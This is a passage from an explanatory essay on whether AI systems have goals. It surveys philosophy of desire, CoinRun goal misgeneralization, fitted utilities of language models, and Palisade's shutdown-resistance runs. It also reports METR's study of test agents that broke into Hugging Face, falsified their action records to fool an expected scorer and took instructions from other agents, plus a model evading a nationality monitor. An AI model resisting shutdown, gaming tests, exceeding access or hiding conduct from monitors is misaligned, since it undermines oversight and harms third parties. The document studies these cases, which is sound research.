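On the pleasure-based theory, calling a number a "reward" is not evidence of desire, because the number need not please anyone. If pleasure is a conscious feeling and language models aren't conscious, then on this theory they have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that many philosophers explain pleasure through desire, so that an experience is pleasant if the subject wants to have it. They suggest that a language agent could have pleasures of this kind if its software made it assess how far each action had advanced its goals. But someone who defines desire by pleasure cannot use this suggestion to show that the agent has desires, because the suggestion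 assumes that it already has them.

Schroeder's learning-based theory looks more promising for a model trained by reward, but it requires the representation that drives the learning to belong to the model itself. When people or a separate network rate replies, their representation of a good reply drives the learning, not the model's. Developers also normally stop adjusting the network after training, so a chatbot in use no longer learns in this way. It can still adapt to examples in a conversation, but that need not involve reward. Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve later ones, comes closer to meeting Schroeder's condition, since its own representation of success changes what it does next.

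The function-based theory of Millikan and Papineau requires a suitable history, which a trained model has and Nora's accidental copy lacks. Training preserves whatever in the network produced good results in the past, somewhat as natural selection preserves hearts that pump. It is hard to say what those results were. In *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's view is that the basic function of a language model is to predict the next word, and that only research can show whether it has also acquired the function of working out how to achieve goals. Later training may have given some of its states the function of helping users, impressing raters, or producing whatever gets a high score. In training, the same replies usually did all three, so we may not be able to tell from the history which of these is a state's function.

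By contrast, researchers wrote the party planner's goal, the sentence about Valentine's Day, into a file. The sentence has its function because of what they intended it to do, as a thermostat's setting does, and not because a training process preserved it for having led to parties. A function-based theorist who requires desires to get their functions from selection or learning would therefore deny that the sentence is a desire, even though the planner's behaviour makes it the clearest example dispositional theorists have.

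## Experiments that infer goals from what AI systems do

When training rewards several goals equally, a system's history doesn't show which of them it has acquired. Researchers can try to find out by putting the system in a situation where those goals would lead to different behaviour. Some of the clearest results come from game-playing agents, which are much simpler than chatbots.

### The coin at the end of the level

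Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the network still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

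Nobody could have predicted this from the agent's behaviour in training, because at least three goals would have produced that behaviour. Moving the coin separates one of them from the other two. To separate those two, the researchers made an end wall that the agent could walk through:

| Possible goal | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved | End wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
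| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Carries on through the wall |

The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" fits best.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is trying to get it, because a character crossing a level often runs into the coin anyway. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid lava and monsters.

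The agent may instead have wanted the coin but failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. This is the familiar problem of separating a desire from a belief. Walking through the wall does not quite solve it, since an agent looking for a coin might keep going right if it believed the coin was there. But that explanation has to attribute an odd belief to the agent, while the goal "move right" explains the behaviour without one.

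More varied training makes the problem less likely to arise. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more often if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent follow it anywhere. A similar method worked less well in a maze, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large. We can learn from these results which kinds of training leave an agent's goal undetermined, but not what the original agent wanted, because an agent with different training is a different agent.

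In two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, it is harder to say that the agent simply overlooked the intended goal, as it might have overlooked the coin. One agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, and it is not obvious which generalisation would be the mistake. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It was trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake.

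These agents might still have only habits that no longer work, rather than goals. Langosco and colleagues tested this distinction in a small grid world, using the comparison between agents and devices. A program that reliably went to where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.07 for a program that got stuck when it started from a new square. So a system can fail at its task and still count as directed at something, if it fails in an organised way.

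### Choices between described outcomes

Researchers can ask a language model what it would choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

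They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

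A model that answered at random would not fit any such set of utilities, because it would often prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random preferences produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

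Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. Part of their evidence is about how models value lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve for the utility of *N* lives, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, and compared the curves to find numbers of lives with equal utility. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o never stated this rate, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it might deny favouring any country if asked. If two countries have the same *a*, a rate of ten to one just means that their values of *b* differ by *a* × ln 10, or about 2.3*a*.

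One objection to inferring values from choices is that the format requires the model to state a preference even if it has none. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that models' answers to questions about values changed a good deal depending on how the questions were presented. When they re-examined the comparison of lives, they found that the ranking depended heavily on making the model choose.

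The order of the options matters too. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always answers "A", each outcome is chosen half the time, so the model is counted as indifferent even though it hasn't compared the outcomes. Averaging keeps this habit from being mistaken for a preference, but it can't distinguish the habit from real indifference.

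Another objection is that these preferences may not be the model's own. To compare the models with American politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as each politician would, and fitted utilities to those answers in the same way. Nobody thinks that the model then had the politician's values. So we can fit utilities to a model's choices when it is only playing a part, and a good fit to its usual answers does not show that it has stopped doing so. Those answers might come from an assistant character that training has taught the model to play. Different models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in the training text.

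The results are still meaningful despite these objections. Coherence across thousands of comparisons is hard to explain as noise, and it could matter a great deal if a model makes real decisions as the assistant character would. But choosing "A" in a comparison does not bring about the outcome that "A" stands for. To show that the fitted utilities describe desires, researchers would need to find that the model also acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

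### Effort on a task

Researchers can give a model a goal and measure how hard it works towards that goal. Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of effort to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Across four main tasks, most models did worse than they should have, given their skills, which were tested separately. Encouraging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

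Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as unwillingness to use a capability. But each task required a model to combine several skills, and combining them may itself be a skill. Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately and stack them, but loses track of its measurements once it starts stacking. Its tower will then be shorter than its results on the two separate tests predict, even if it is fully willing to do the task. Testing the combination separately would help, but a test of everything the task requires would be the same as the task itself.

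*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses the same difficulty by changing the situation, much as the CoinRun experiments did. It starts with standard capability tests, then alters the agent's environment in ways that leave the task equally hard. An agent that was following a goal should do as well as before, and this one did. It also coped with tasks in which it had to reach one goal on the way to another. However, harder tasks affected it, and so did irrelevant features that looked like goals. The effect of the irrelevant features is the bigger problem for identifying the agent's goal, because an agent that mostly heads for the right place may still be responding partly to what the place looks like.

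### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models resisted being shut down. It gave each model a series of simple maths problems and control of a computer. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The researchers counted how often the model interfered with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked it to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

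This behaviour, which many readers took as evidence of a drive for self-preservation, would also be expected of a model whose only goal was to finish the problems, since it couldn't finish them if the computer was off. The instructions were to work through all the problems and also to allow a shutdown, with no indication of which mattered more.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation. They read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it focused on completing the task. They then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if that left problems unsolved. Both Gemini and o3 stopped resisting. If the models had wanted above all to keep running, a clearer instruction should not have made so much difference.

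This is good evidence against a strong desire for self-preservation in that situation, but a weak one could have been present and outweighed by the desire to follow a clear instruction. In further experiments that Palisade published later in 2025, several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even though the instructions explicitly told them not to. Resistance depended both on how clear the instruction was and on how far the wording brought up self-preservation. Unclear instructions therefore do not explain every case, though a model that resists more when the prompt talks about survival may just be responding to that suggestion.

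In Palisade's original experiment, the goals of completing the task and continuing to run led to the same action, just as the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end wall did in CoinRun. A modified experiment could separate Palisade's two goals by letting a model complete its task only if it allowed the computer to shut down. A model with the goal of completing the task would then allow the shutdown, but one with the goal of continuing to run would not.

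Another drawback of artificial situations is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave as it thinks the test requires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of a given prompt most likely had. Gemini very often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher when the prompt came from a well-known test of honesty, but seldom when it came from a real user. However, the question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so this result does not show that it was suspicious when it took the test.

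### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and his co-authors compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some observers thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs repeated what his teachers had just signed.

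Summerfield and his co-authors think researchers who studied language in apes relied too much on striking anecdotes, too readily saw human traits in animals, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. They see the same faults in some studies of AI scheming. We can learn little from one remarkable transcript unless we know how many unremarkable ones the researchers discarded, and what the model does in a comparison condition where it has nothing to gain.

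The comparison only partly fits the shutdown experiments. Palisade counted its runs and compared two sets of instructions, but at first it had no condition that could separate the explanation people found exciting from the dull one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a similar point with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining in the same way to an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the second explanation is more plausible.

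Terrace could not repeat the chimpanzee Nim's lessons with a different teacher, but researchers can give the same language model thousands of slightly different prompts. They can therefore follow Summerfield's advice more easily and have less excuse not to.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Few experiments involve behaviour this elaborate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days in all. They studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for one another on an improvised message board.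 About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. Each had to use one particular flaw to obtain a piece of text called a flag. This was impossible for some of the tasks, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given one of those. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, as one might guess.

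The best evidence for this is that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already found a way to work out the flag for any task. They kept looking because they believed the scorer would also read the record of what each agent had done and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. An observer who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found it very hard to explain the attack as an attempt to pass the test.

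METR also had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and label every motive that each agent expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and the like | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
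| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures do little to separate the rival explanations, since at least 86 of the agents must have had both motives. The labelling systems therefore also picked a main motive for each agent. For about 60% of agents, it was understanding or getting access to the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that an agent might want records of other attempts for reasons other than copying a solution.

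These figures are uncertain. The METR team had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did most of the analysis, also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the team found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The sample also covers only one hour, and agents that joined when hundreds of others were already involved may have had different reasons from those that started the attack.

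A leading organiser on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software the agents were supposed to exploit. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which is what we would expect if it cared about Hugging Face only as a means to something else. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

The agents presumably also wanted to understand the scorer as a means to an end, but it is less clear what that end was. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result, which is odd if each agent wanted only to pass its own test. They often wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". However, many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher also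 pointed out that the agents had sometimes been trained to work with other agents, and may have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate that possibility. Many of the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and just hoped to find something useful.

### Stated reasoning

Most of what METR knows about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text that a model writes for itself while working on a problem. METR can use this text to distinguish between motives that would produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that downloads a file of other agents' attempts may be looking for a solution or for a clue about scoring, and it may write which in its chain of thought.

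A chain of thought does not directly reveal a model's goals, though, because the model may produce that text for reasons that have little to do with how it reached its decision. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that a plainly stated intention to deceive is usually enough evidence that a current model has that intention, partly because current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But it warns that the absence of a stated intention is weak evidence that there is none, and more capable models may need to write down less.

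*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives an example in which behaviour alone looks suspicious. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. The model may have been trying to hide what it was doing, or training may just have left it with a habit of describing some people more harshly, without any representation of the monitor. The paper considers the habit more likely because the training was so narrow.

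The reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face may be more trustworthy than the record of their actions, because they seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. They worked hard on ways to falsify the record, which they expected the scorer to read, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning. At least 96 of the records showed an agent apparently doing one thing when it had really done another. The cases that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but in these cases the reasoning was a better guide to what the agent was doing than the record of its behaviour.

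If agents came to expect that someone would judge them by their reasoning, this advantage could disappear. Researchers would then need to compare what the agents wrote with what they did in situations where a false account would be hard to keep up.

### Internal measurements

Researchers can also look for goals in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier or formula trained to predict something from those numbers. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utility of an outcome from the activations that its description produced. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to test whether an agent's activations contain information relevant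 to its goal before and after it reasons.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A model trained on text about what people like could represent how desirable a kayak is even if this never affects its decisions. To show that the representation affects the model's choices, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the choices changed to match.

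An unsuccessful probe shows even less. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program need not represent discovered attacks anywhere, because the pattern results from its search through possible moves. A goal might likewise show in everything a system does without being in any one place in the network where a probe could find it.

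Internal measurements can also conflict with behaviour, and the CoinRun agent is an unusually clear case. One output of its network, the actor, chose the moves, and the other, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used these estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates to positions at the end wall, and that having a coin in view made no noticeable difference. When the agent could walk through the wall, it left the position with the highest estimate and kept going right.

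Someone who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent wanted to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. The critic plays no part in choosing moves after training, which is a good reason to infer this agent's goal from its behaviour instead. But that reason depends on knowing what each part of the network does. Researchers know this about the CoinRun agent because they designed it with two outputs, but a language model's network has no part labelled as the one that sets its goals.
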